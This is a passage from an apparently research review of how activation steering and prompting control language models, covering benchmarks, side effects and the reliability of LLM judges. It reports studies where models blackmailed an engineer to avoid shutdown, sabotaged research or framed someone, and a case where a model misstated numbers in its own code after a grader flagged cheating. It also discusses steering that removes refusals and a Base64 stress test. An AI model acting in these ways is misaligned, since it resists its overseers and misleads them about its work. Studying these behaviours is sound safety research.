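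Most methods expressed the concept about as strongly in the other languages, but their responses were less relevant to the request. Relevance losses grew for 11 of the 13 methods with a large enough English gain to calculate a ratio, although the increase for full fine-tuning was only 0.001. The two exceptions, FLAS and the single-layer version of A-PSR, expressed the concept less, which left more of the response for answering the request. On the 9B model, relevance losses grew for 14 of 15 methods.

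Retention therefore mixes two kinds of failure. Difference in means and FLAS have similar ratios, but difference in means still expressed the concept while its relevance and fluency got much worse, and FLAS lost over half of its effect on the concept.

The ratio can also make a weak method look strong, as the hierarchy compliance rate can for a weak model. On the 9B model, steering with a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) had the highest retention, 1.23, because its combined gain rose from 0.21 in English to 0.26 in the other languages. A-PSR's retention was 0.96, but its gain in the other languages was more than four times the linear probe's.

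### Changing one safety behaviour changes others

SteerScope steers towards mostly harmless topics and checks safety as a side effect. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered safety-related behaviour itself. They used five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to reduce hallucinations (claims that contradict or lack support in the sources), social bias or refusals of harmful requests. They then looked for changes across 18 datasets covering nine aspects of safety, including flattery, moral judgment and reasoning. Removing refusals is an attack, and they included it to find out what else changes when someone disables a safeguard. They didn't test increasing refusals because it tends to make models refuse everything.

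They measure the intended effect as the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved. If a score rises from 60% to 70%, the effect is 10/40, or 25%. They call the side effects entanglement:

entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)²)

where y and y′ are the scores before and after steering on each dataset outside the target. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling. If one score rises by 3 points and another falls by 3, the entanglement is 3 points, whereas SteerScope's composite would record no net damage.

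Removing refusals worked best, with the two strongest methods achieving more than half of the possible change on Llama and Qwen. It also had the largest side effects. Averaged over methods and models, entanglement was 12.9 percentage points for social behaviours, which include flattering users and posing as a person, 9.7 points for moral judgment, and only 0.9 for reasoning. Some individual results were far more extreme, with social behaviours degrading by up to 76%. Steering against hallucination moved political answers by as much as 25% to the right in one model and 28% to the left in another.

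Side effects are not always harmful, so Siu and colleagues also split them by direction. They left out political views, since neither direction counts as harm. Of 990 changes outside the targets, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. Harmful changes made up 84.3% of the sum of squared changes, so they were larger as well as more common.

Dividing the effect by the entanglement gives a single figure for the trade-off, but a weak intervention can still score well. A method called LAT had ratios above 7 for reducing bias in Gemma and Qwen, while the best methods for removing refusals had ratios between 4.6 and 9.7. But no method achieved even 20% of the possible reduction in bias, and LAT's ratios were high because it changed very little overall.

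The damage depended heavily on the settings. By default, Siu and colleagues rejected any setting that changed the model's next-word probabilities too much on ordinary harmless instructions. Without this filter, steering against refusals and hallucinations had a stronger effect, but entanglement often more than doubled. They also tried steering only when a prompt's activations resembled those of the target category. For refusals, this matched the effect of unfiltered steering, with side effects close to those of filtered steering. It worked less well for bias, because the activations for bias questions were too similar to those for ordinary prompts.

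### When steering lowers exam scores

Reasoning barely changed in those tests, but Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) found severe losses in *Mind the Performance Gap*. They tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that turns a plain-language request into settings for sparse autoencoder features. They applied 14 requests, such as to be funny or concise, to Llama models answering 171 MMLU questions, three from each of 57 subjects. GPT-4o-mini rated the models' written reasoning from 1 to 5 for the requested behaviour and for coherence.

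| Model | Method | Behaviour | Coherence | Correct answers, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No steering | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1 |
| | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2 |
| | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3 |
| | Both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No steering | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5 |
| | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9 |
| | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4 |
| | Both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0 |

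Auto Steer reduced the 8B model's accuracy by 17.8 percentage points and the 70B model's by 12.1. On the 8B model, combining Auto Steer with a prompt did better in all three columns than using Auto Steer alone.

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting offers the best balance. That is a generous reading of the 70B result, where the prompt preserved accuracy but raised the behaviour score by only 0.02. Some requests left little to change because exam answers are already professional and analytical, and the unsteered models scored about 4.9 for professionalism. Accuracy fell most for behaviours that exam answers normally lack. With Auto Steer, the 8B model's accuracy fell to 32.2% when it was made humorous and, when it was made "educational and accessible", to 24.7%, about what guessing would achieve on four-option questions.

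Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from these losses. First, the researchers marked a response wrong if it lacked the required answer tag, so some of the drop reflects missing answers rather than incorrect ones. Missing answers are still bad for users, but they don't show that the model lost knowledge. Second, the researchers tested only the strength that the vendor recommended. That is a fair test of the product as customers would first use it, but it gives only one point on the trade-off curve, and a weaker setting might have done much less damage.

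The design probably also explains much of the disagreement with Siu and colleagues. Their filter had already removed the most disruptive settings, and their models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, so errors could not build up over a page of reasoning. The two studies also used different steering methods and targets, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed.

### What a composite counts

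An equal-weight composite can understate serious harm. Suppose steering made a model that had refused every harmful request comply with all of them, and changed nothing else. SteerScope's composite loss would be 1/11, or 0.09, which is less than A-PSR's 0.12, even though a company with a public chatbot would not consider this the milder damage.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* recalculated the composite with a million random sets of weights to test whether the main result depended on equal weights. When every possible set was equally likely, prompting remained undominated in more than 99.8% of draws on both models. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, it remained undominated in 88.6% of draws on the 2B model and 92.1% on the 9B model. An activation method might therefore dominate prompting for someone who cares about only one or two kinds of damage, but for almost nobody else.

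Some metrics can fall further than others. Fluency can drop from 2 to 0, but a model that guesses on a two-option test still scores about 50%. Dividing by the full width of the scale therefore gives multiple-choice tests less influence than their equal weights suggest. Changing a metric's weight has the same effect as changing its scale, so the million random draws of the weights also cover this problem.

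Weighing the intended effect against the damage can only take account of damage that was measured. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) estimated how much damage could go unmeasured. They steered three open models towards one behaviour at a time, at five strengths, and had an LLM judge rate every response on 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour significantly changed about 22 to 33 others on average, while steering with random vectors changed almost nothing. The typical significant change was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4.

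Many of these changes followed one pattern, in which responses became more elaborate or more terse. A tester could therefore detect much of the damage with a few well-chosen measures, but about half of the significant links remained when Ong and colleagues removed this pattern. The links also aren't symmetric, so a tester who has measured the effect in one direction can't assume the other. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

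The remaining choice is each method's strength, which SteerScope picks using the same examples that it then scores. It acknowledges that this may be too optimistic. The bias favours activation steering, because most adjustable methods had 14 strengths to choose from while the tailored prompt had one setting, so it can't explain the main result. But figures such as A-PSR's gain of 1.30 points may be a little too high.

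The problem is more serious when someone relies on a chosen strength to stay within a limit. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) looks for the largest behavioural gain that keeps losses on a set of protected benchmarks within a budget. Only 37.5% of the settings chosen for a 1% budget stayed within it on new data, compared with 72.7% for a 3% budget. Even the settings that stayed within budget could harm abilities that the protected benchmarks don't measure.

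Using one strength for all 500 concepts has the opposite bias, because it penalizes methods whose best strength varies. In tests on seven emotions, Xenos and colleagues found that the averaged curve for PCA, which steers along the direction in which activations vary most, lay well below the curve for contrastive activation addition. When they chose the strength separately for each emotion, PCA scored higher. The ranking also depended on how much damage they allowed. Their own method ranked first when they required a quality of at least 75, 80 or 85 out of 100. At 90, its increase in the target emotion fell to 17%, behind another method's 25%.

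### What adjustable strength is worth

Despite its main result, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* argues that activation steering is useful because it is adjustable and can produce strong effects. Adjustability is a real advantage, since a developer can set the strength to 1.2 instead of 1.0, whereas Tabach found that words such as "slightly" don't adjust the effect reliably.

The second advantage is smaller than it looks, because a blunter prompt can also produce a stronger effect. SteerScope's other prompt tells the model that it must include the concept even if the answer makes no sense. With English requests on the 9B model, this prompt raised concept expression by 1.45, slightly more than A-PSR at its chosen strength. But it lowered relevance by 0.51, compared with 0.20 for A-PSR. A-PSR reduced fluency more, but a developer who needs a strong effect and relevant answers has a reason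 to prefer it.

Steering may also do less damage if it stops early. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next four, and then let the model continue without steering. They tested four models from the Qwen3 and OLMo 3 families on five tasks. Brief steering often kept most of the effect of steering every token and preserved more of the model's ability. For example, a model steered at a single token began its reply to a request for drug-synthesis instructions with "Sorry" and went on to refuse without further steering.

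Whether brief steering beat prompting depended on the task. Prompts worked well for sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box. Steering had more effect on safety and on getting the answer in plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that models tend to box such answers, so a prompt for plain text asks them to go against that tendency. If so, steering may be most useful when a prompt asks for something the model tends not to do. SteerScope's topic-insertion tests don't cover that case.

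Zhu and Zhu chose the steering strength on separate tuning data, but when they compared different durations, they accepted any setting that kept at least 80% of the unsteered model's capability score. A 20% drop would be a serious loss in many products. For the safety task, they measured capability with exam questions, which don't test whether a model steered towards refusal also refuses harmless requests.

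## Testing whether control lasts beyond the conditions in which it was set up

A company that builds a control method into a product has to choose the method's settings before it knows what users will type, so a fair test imposes the same limit. The tester builds the intervention on one set of examples, chooses its strength and other settings on a second, and scores it on a third without changing anything. To learn whether control lasts, the tester also scores it with the same settings on out-of-distribution inputs, which differ in kind from those used to build or tune the method.

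Without this rule, luck inflates the result. Suppose a researcher tries 15 settings on the same 200 questions, and each setting has a true success rate of 10%. If their scores vary independently, the highest score will average about 14%. On new questions, the setting that earned it would average 10%.

### Vectors that work backwards on some inputs

Early studies of steering vectors mostly reported average effects. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on each input separately. They applied contrastive activation addition to Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen1.5 14B Chat, using 40 datasets of two-option questions. They used 40% of the questions in each dataset to build the vector, 10% to choose settings and 50% to test it.

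For each question they measured

m = logit(wanted answer) − logit(other answer)

where a logit is the raw score a model gives an answer before it converts the scores into probabilities. They did this at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line through the results. The slope of that line is their measure of steerability, and a negative slope means that the vector works backwards on that question.

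If the slope is 2 on 60 questions and −1 on another 40, the average is 0.8 and the vector seems to work, even though it pushes the model the wrong way on 40% of the questions. In several of the real datasets, almost half the questions had negative slopes. A negative slope doesn't always change the answer, since a model whose m falls from 5 to 4 still picks the wanted option.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had balanced how often the wanted answer was A or B, but many vectors still worked better for one letter than the other, and which letter worked better differed between datasets. In many datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

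They also added text encouraging or discouraging the behaviour to the prompts, without rebuilding the vectors. Behaviours that were easy to steer mostly stayed easy to steer, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but the effect was smaller on average. Vectors transferred slightly better between prompts under which the unsteered model behaved similarly, which is a drawback because people want to use steering to produce behaviour a model doesn't normally show.

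Both models are old, and choosing between two options is a limited test of behaviour. Later work has made the failures more predictable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering is more reliable when the differences between paired examples point in similar directions, and when activations for the two behaviours form well-separated groups. A developer can check both conditions before steering the model.

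### One strength, three tests

*FaithSteer-BENCH*, released in March 2026, tests four steering methods on eight behaviours with multiple-choice questions. It chooses one steering strength for each method on each model, using separate data, and keeps it for every later measurement. It measures the effect of steering on ordinary questions and under six kinds of stress, as well as the change in general ability on four benchmarks.

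In one stress test, the researchers rebuilt the vector from a small part of its data. In the other five, they changed the prompt by telling the model it was being evaluated, ordering it to side with humans, relabelling the options from A and B to 1 and 2, translating the questions into Chinese, or encoding them in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols.

Only refusal has results for all six, from two methods (contrastive activation addition and inference-time intervention) on four models. The table gives the pass criteria and how many of the eight method-model pairs met them. "Target probability" is the average probability that the model gives to the desired answer.

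| Test | Needed to pass | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | target probability of at least 0.70, up by at least 0.15; accuracy up by at least 5 points; variance across inputs no more than 0.02 | 0 of 8 |
| Retained ability | average benchmark score down by no more than 2 points | 4 of 8 |
| Stress | at least 80% of the target probability kept in the worst condition | 1 of 8 |

Contrastive activation addition passed the ability test on all four models, while inference-time intervention failed it on all of them, losing 5 to 11 points. This may be partly because the strength was chosen for the largest effect, without accounting for damage.

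The criteria for effect are demanding, and none of the 128 published combinations of eight behaviours, four methods and four models meets all of them. Contrastive activation addition came closest, on hallucination in Gemma 7B, where it raised the target probability from 0.66 to 0.80 and missed the required increase by about 0.01. Because no combination passes, the verdicts can't be used to rank the methods, and the underlying figures are more useful.

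The stress verdicts have a different problem. They depend on the ratio

retention = target probability under stress / target probability on ordinary questions

The one pair that passed, contrastive activation addition on Gemma 7B, fell from 0.58 to 0.48. This counts as 83% retention, even though 0.48 is about what guessing gives on a two-option question. Any method that starts at 0.625 or below can fall to 0.5 and still pass, while one that starts at 0.77 has to stay above 0.61.

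Base64 also caused most of the failures, and seven of the eight pairs would have passed without it. Every pair's target probability under Base64 was between 0.46 and 0.51, which may only mean that these small models couldn't decode the questions. The ratio has no baseline from an unsteered model under the same stress, so it can't distinguish a loss of control from a loss of comprehension. It also can't show whether steering caused an improvement. Telling Llama 2 13B that it was in an evaluation raised its target probability from 0.75 to 0.86 with contrastive activation addition, but the added text might have done that without any steering. Running the unsteered model in each condition would resolve both problems.

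### Rules that the prompt never states

*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested steering on more practical tasks. Its five domains are following rules about the form of an answer, deciding when to use tools, solving mathematics problems, shortening written reasoning, and judging whether an agent's next command is safe. The models tested were Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

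In the first domain, the researchers steered the model to follow rules that weren't in its prompt. The five rules were to write in lowercase, use one sentence, avoid commas, end with a question, and end with the exact words "Hope this helps!" To build a vector, the researchers recorded the model's activations on 100 questions with and without an added instruction such as "Answer in lowercase". They then steered the model while it answered 200 other questions without the instruction. Answers also had to be coherent and address the question, which an LLM judge checked.

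Success depended heavily on the rule. The four methods that add a single vector built from contrasting examples produced acceptable lowercase answers 79–89.5% of the time. Their best results for one-sentence answers ranged from 71% on Qwen to 13% on Gemma. No steering method produced the exact ending on any model, which fits earlier evidence from SteerEval that constant vectors are bad at placing particular words. Qwen ended 16% of its answers with a question without steering, and no steering method improved on that.

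Inference-time intervention changes a few attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in the text. It chooses the heads from which a simple classifier can best read the behaviour. For the exact ending, classifiers reading 650 of Qwen's 1,152 heads labelled all 40 examples correctly, but changing 48 heads chosen this way never produced the ending. Information about an instruction can evidently be easy to read from a head that has little influence on whether the model follows it.

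An ordinary prompt that stated the rule succeeded 89.9–95.6% of the time on average, compared with 28.0–39.3% for the best steering method on each model. A developer who can put the rule in the prompt therefore has little reason to leave it out. Prompting was the easier task because the prompt could name the rule, but steering had an advantage too. Cai and colleagues picked its best layer and strength for each rule using the same 200 questions that they scored. This violates the requirement for fixed settings, and a test that met it would probably have widened the gap.

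### A better first decision and a worse follow-up

In the tool domain, a model receives a request and a list of tools. It should call a tool if it has everything it needs, ask for any missing information, and decline if no tool fits. For example, if a user asks it to "adjust the sound level", it should ask what volume they want. When the user answers 70, it should call the volume tool with that number.

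The test of the first decision uses 600 requests, 200 of each kind. In the 400 cases where the model should have asked or declined, a scripted second turn supplies the missing information or tool while the steering stays on. The model passes the follow-up measure only if it gets both turns right. A separate test uses 600 longer conversations, in which the model runs simulated tools and later steps depend on earlier ones. The table shows success rates in percent, including those for unstated rules.

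| Test | Model | No steering | Prompt | Best steering method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated rule | Qwen3-8B | 3.2 | 95.6 | 39.3 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5 | 90.9 | 28.0 |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 0.5 | 89.9 | 34.0 |
| First tool decision | Qwen3-8B | 32.00 | 40.50 | 42.00 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 25.67 | 41.00 | 29.17 |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 38.67 | 65.67 | 46.33 |
| Decision and follow-up | Qwen3-8B | 13.00 | 24.50 | 18.25 |
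| | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.00 | 20.75 | 4.00 |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 20.50 | 45.25 | 26.50 |
| Longer conversation | Qwen3-8B | 8.33 | 9.50 | 10.50 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 3.00 | 4.67 | 7.00 |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.17 |

On Qwen3-8B, PCA scored highest on first decisions, at 42.00% against 40.50% for prompting, so a test that stopped after one turn would have ranked it first. On the follow-up measure, PCA scored 16.25% against 24.50% for prompting. PCA's lead on the first decision was nine requests out of 600, which could easily be chance, but it trailed by 33 cases out of 400 on the follow-up.

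The steering itself may have caused the drop, because a vector that pushes the model to ask for information keeps pushing after the user has supplied it, when the model should act. The steered model doesn't always fail to act, though. In one published example, Qwen steered with PCA asked which company's shares the user meant and then looked up the right one, whereas the unsteered model had guessed. The two measures also cover different requests, because the follow-up leaves out those where the model should call a tool at once. If PCA did especially well on those requests, that would explain part of the difference.

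In the longer conversations, the best steering method beat prompting on all three models, by 6 conversations out of 600 on Qwen, 14 on Llama and 1 on Gemma. Picking the best of several steering methods after seeing the results favours steering here too. The highest score was only 10.5%.

### The same settings on harder problems

Cai and colleagues did follow the rule in the mathematics domain. They built each vector from 160 MATH500 problems, chose the settings on 60 others, and tested them on the remaining 280. They then used the same settings on 40 problems from AMC 2023 and 30 from AIME 2024, two mathematics competitions.

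On Qwen, all five steering methods improved the MATH500 score, from 81.4% to between 82.9% and 84.3%, but none improved the AMC score. On AIME, LAT raised the number of correct answers from three to eight, while a prompt raised it to six. On Llama, LAT raised the AMC score from 25% to 35% but lowered the number of correct AIME answers from two to one. These results give no evidence that gains carry over reliably, but the AMC and AIME sets are too small to rule this out.

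Steering also did poorly at shortening reasoning. Prompting Qwen to be brief cut its reasoning by 41.5% and its accuracy by 3.6 points, while no steering method cut the length by more than 3.2%. On Llama, the linear probe cut the length by 22.8%, but accuracy fell from 50.6% to 33.8%. Prompting shortened the reasoning by more and left accuracy at 47.2%.

In the safety domain, LAT scored slightly higher than prompting on Qwen, at 48.3% against 46.9%. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that unsteered Qwen called all but six of the 288 commands unsafe. LAT correctly labeled 38 commands as safe and prompting 34, and neither missed a dangerous one. A lead of four commands is weak evidence, especially since the researchers reported results for the settings that scored best on the test data. The domain also tests only whether a model labels commands correctly, not whether steering would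 stop an agent from running a dangerous one.

### Training on cases that resemble the test

Similarly, a developer can train a model on cases so close to the test that the score no longer indicates how the model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic had found that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 not to do this. Its main score is the average of three tests, in which the model has an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

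| Training data | Size (million tokens) | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action | 30 | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action with more ethical reasoning | about 30 | about 3% |
| The same method, larger set | about 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 | about 1% |

In the second and third rows, every training example showed the model behaving well in a situation much like the test. To get more reasoning into the third row's examples, the researchers added instructions about values such as honesty and openness while generating the answers, then removed them before training. The difference between 15% and 3% is therefore good evidence that explanations helped on the test, although the instructions may have changed the answers in other ways.

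The advice data differed more from the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, with no tools. Yet an advice dataset less than a twentieth the size of the largest dataset worked about as well. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave.

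Kutasov and colleagues used a separate automated audit of many kinds of misbehaviour to see whether the improvement carried over to other situations. Training on test-like dilemmas improved the test score but not the audit result, and the model trained on advice had the best overall audit result. They conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour carries over further than showing the behaviour alone. The evidence doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasons, because the largest set of test-like dilemmas also contained reasoning, and the model trained on it still did worse on the audit. The unfamiliar setting of the advice data may have mattered as much.

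Anthropic saw the same pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Training on artificial dilemmas like these reduced the model's blackmail rate to nearly zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on such dilemmas. Even a small change to a test can affect a model's behavior. On the research sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude.

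Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Neither targeted the tests, but training on both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. In another, the benefit of such training lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning. But that round also aimed at harmless behaviour, so training for an unrelated skill would have been a harder test.

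Earlier training can make it harder to predict how a fine-tuned model will behave in new situations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same fine-tuning and found that they could adopt different values, depending on which documents about intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand. The effect of fine-tuning data on one model may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on another. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that one reason Anthropic works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the need to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

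### What a test without failures can show

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests. Kutasov and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee safety in all situations, but a zero does limit how often a model is likely to fail in the situations tested. As with GenCtrl's runs, the chance that n independent trials all miss a failure of probability p is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

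(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, 1,000 trials would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For n trials without a failure, the limit is about 3/n, so lowering it to one in a million would take three million such trials. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n. The same formula applies to successes, so a steering method that never produced "Hope this helps!" in 200 answers probably has a success rate below 1.5% on questions of that kind.

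Repeating the same few scenarios makes the sample look larger than it is. Suppose a tester runs ten scenarios 100 times each and sees no failures. If a scenario that can go wrong does so nearly every time, the 1,000 runs provide little more information than running each scenario once. With no failures in ten runs, the exact one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 26%.

Changed conditions break the inference altogether, because the formula describes only the mix of cases from which the trials came. Suppose a tenth of real conversations are of a kind that the test left out, and the model fails in 5% of them. The overall failure rate is then at least 0.5%, already above the 0.3% limit, and more trials of the old kind would never reveal it. If the test leaves out a share s of real use, the most it can support is

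overall limit = s + (1 − s) · 3/n

because nothing rules out failure in every untested case. With s = 0.1 and n = 1,000, that is 10.3%.

A developer can create such a gap without noticing. If the developer trains a model on test-like cases until the failures stop, those cases no longer represent how the model behaves elsewhere, as the Sonnet 4.5 results suggest. Attackers widen the gap by looking for inputs the developer didn't try. A new version of the model also needs new trials, because the old ones tested a different system.

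Testing each condition separately helps with the conditions a tester can think of. If 150 trials of each of 20 kinds of conversation produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 2% for any one kind, with 95% confidence. For all 20 limits to hold together with 95% confidence, each has to be about 6/n, where n is the number of trials of each kind, or 4% here. Neither figure applies to a kind of conversation that the tester left out.

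## Whether the scores themselves can be trusted

A run of 1,000 trials without a failure puts an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate only if the readout would have caught every failure. If it misses half of them, the limit doubles to 0.6%. Readout errors also affect measured gains, losses and rankings, and can make control look either stronger or weaker than it is.

### Four kinds of readout

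A tester can score an output with a programmed rule, a classifier trained on labelled texts, an LLM judge, or human readers.

| Readout | What it measures directly | What it can miss | How to validate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | a countable feature, such as commas or syllables | meaning, and requirements that cover only part of a text | read a sample of the outputs that pass and fail |
| Trained classifier | resemblance to the texts it learned from | anything unlike those texts, such as damaged output | compare it with human labels on the tested model's own outputs |
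| LLM judge | another model's rating under written instructions | small violations, tone, and which instruction has priority | compare it with several people, separately for each test condition |
| People | how a text strikes a reader | facts that the text hides, such as what an agent's code does | have people label independently and measure how far they agree |

A rule gives the same result every time, but it works only if a program can find the text it applies to. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ten titles of no more than eight words each. A program can easily count the words, but it first has to separate the titles from the rest of the response. A request to put every adjective that expresses a feeling in bold is harder to check, because someone has to decide which words qualify.

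Classifiers can learn the wrong cue. One trained to score formality using office emails and text messages might treat lower-case letters as a sign of informality. Steering that removed capitals would then lower the formality score even if the wording stayed formal. An LLM judge is more flexible, since the tester can describe almost any objective to it in words, but it may apply the description differently than the tester intended.

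People come closest to an objective such as tone, because the effect on a reader is what the user wanted. They still disagree. When two of Wen's annotators independently marked whether responses met each requirement, they agreed 92% of the time. But most responses met most requirements, so two people who ticked "met" without reading would also have agreed often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

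The annotators' kappa was 0.67. In a later check, agreement with the final labels was 95% and kappa was 0.87. Responses in the finished data met 74.6% of the requirements, so a judge that approved everything would be right 74.6% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

Convincing text can also mislead human readers. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an automated grader that marked some of Claude Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating. Peralice, a pseudonymous researcher, skimmed what the model had written about those solutions and suspected a bug in the grader. On a closer look, peralice found that the model had misstated the numbers in its own code. The grader was right, and overruling it after the first human check would have introduced an error.

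### What judge error does to a measured effect

Suppose a judge decides whether each response shows the intended behaviour. Let t be the true rate of the behaviour, f the false-positive rate (how often the judge sees the behaviour where it is absent) and g the false-negative rate (how often it misses the behaviour where it is present). The measured rate is

measured rate = t(1 − g) + (1 − t)f

Suppose steering raises the true rate of a behavior from 5% to 30%, and the judge has a 10% false positive rate and a 5% false negative rate. Before steering, the measured rate is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 14.25%. Afterwards it is 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.10, or 35.5%. The measured gain is 21.25 percentage points, but the true gain is 25.

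The distortion looks worse as a ratio. The true rate rose by a factor of 6, but the measured rate rose by a factor of only 2.5, because two-thirds of the responses the judge flagged before steering were false alarms.

If the error rates stay the same, the false positives cancel in the subtraction, and the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by 1 − f − g, where f and g are the two error rates. Here that factor is 0.85. Constant error rates of this size can therefore make a real effect look smaller, but they can't create one. A tester who knows the error rates can recover the true gain by dividing the measured gain, 21.25, by 0.85.

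Steering can change the judge's error rates, though, particularly when it garbles the text. A judge might wrongly find the theme of weddings in a response that repeats "wedding" in broken sentences, which adds false positives. A stricter judge might mark the theme as absent because the sentences are broken, even when it is there, which adds false negatives. In the table, the true rates are always 5% and 30%, and the judge's error rates before steering are as above.

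| Judge's errors after steering | Measured before, % | Measured after, % | Measured gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 14.25 | 35.50 | 21.25 |
| False positives rise to 20% | 14.25 | 42.50 | 28.25 |
| False negatives rise to 40% | 14.25 | 25.00 | 10.75 |
| Both | 14.25 | 32.00 | 17.75 |

The measured gain can now be too high or too low, and the tester can't tell which without checking the judge on steered text. If steering had no effect on the behaviour but raised false positives to 20%, the test would record a gain of 9.5 points. Such errors can also change which method ranks higher. A method that garbles text enough to raise false positives this much, and truly gains 20 points, would score 24.5, while a cleaner method that truly gains 25 would score 21.25.

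### How good are LLM judges?

IF-RewardBench, released in March 2026, tests the judges. For each of 842 instructions, one model wrote all eight responses, so that judges couldn't use differences in style between models to guess which response was better. People marked which requirements each response met, except for some rules that programs checked. Wen and colleagues then kept pairs in which one response met every requirement that the other did and at least one more, and two annotators had to confirm each pair. Judges had to rank the responses correctly, either by marking each requirement on a checklist or by comparing whole responses without a checklist.

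The score is Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if a judge orders every pair correctly, −1 if it reverses every pair and about 0 if it guesses. With the checklist, the best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.609, while people who had not helped build the data scored 0.755. The researchers had removed the ambiguous pairs, so both scores could well be lower on everyday cases.

Judges were much better at confirming that a response met a requirement than at noticing a violation, which usually matters more in a control test. Wen and colleagues measured each skill with F1, which combines the share of cases a judge finds with the share of its reports that are correct. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.845 for requirements met and 0.335 for violations. A judge that approved everything would score about 0.85 for requirements met and 0 for violations.

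Good results on earlier tests did not reliably predict good results on IF-RewardBench. On LLMBar, an older test that asks which of two responses follows an instruction, DeepSeek V3.2 chose correctly 88.1% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 83.1%. On IF-RewardBench without a checklist, their scores, measured as Kendall correlations (τ), were 0.288 and 0.054. To compare the two scales, τ can be converted to the share of pairs a judge orders correctly, which is (1 + τ)/2 if there are no ties. This gives about 64% for DeepSeek and 53% for Llama, where guessing would give 50%. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model (a classifier trained to score responses as people would), matched DeepSeek on LLMBar but scored only 0.133 on IF-RewardBench, the best result of the eight reward models.

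The worst results came from a subset of instructions in which the system message and the user often conflicted. Without a checklist, 14 of 16 judges did worse than chance, because they tended to prefer responses that obeyed the user over the system message. GLM-4.6 scored −0.568, which means it ordered about 22% of pairs correctly. In a test of whether models follow the system message, such a judge would give higher scores to the models that don't. Giving the judge a checklist of the requirements probably helps. Across all the tasks with system messages, GLM-4.6 scored 0.409 with the checklist and 0.189 without it.

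Asking a judge several times and taking the majority answer helped less. With the checklist, five votes raised GLM-4.6's score from 0.422 to 0.484, and more votes didn't raise it further. Voting can average out random errors, but a judge that gets the priority of two instructions wrong may do so every time.

Poor ranking does less harm in some uses. When judges used a checklist to pick the best of eight responses to new requests, Llama 3.3 70B's choices met 81.0% of the requirements, compared with 85.1% for Gemini 3 Flash's. A company that only wants to discard bad drafts might accept that difference, but it is too large for a researcher measuring a five-point effect.

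### The same judge with 94% agreement

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (May 2026) report a far better result for a version of the same Llama model. They used the model as a judge to sort responses into three groups: normal, related to the target concept, and corrupted. The third group is a sensible precaution, because the judge doesn't have to decide whether gibberish expresses the concept. A human annotator who followed the same definitions agreed with the judge on 94% of the responses.

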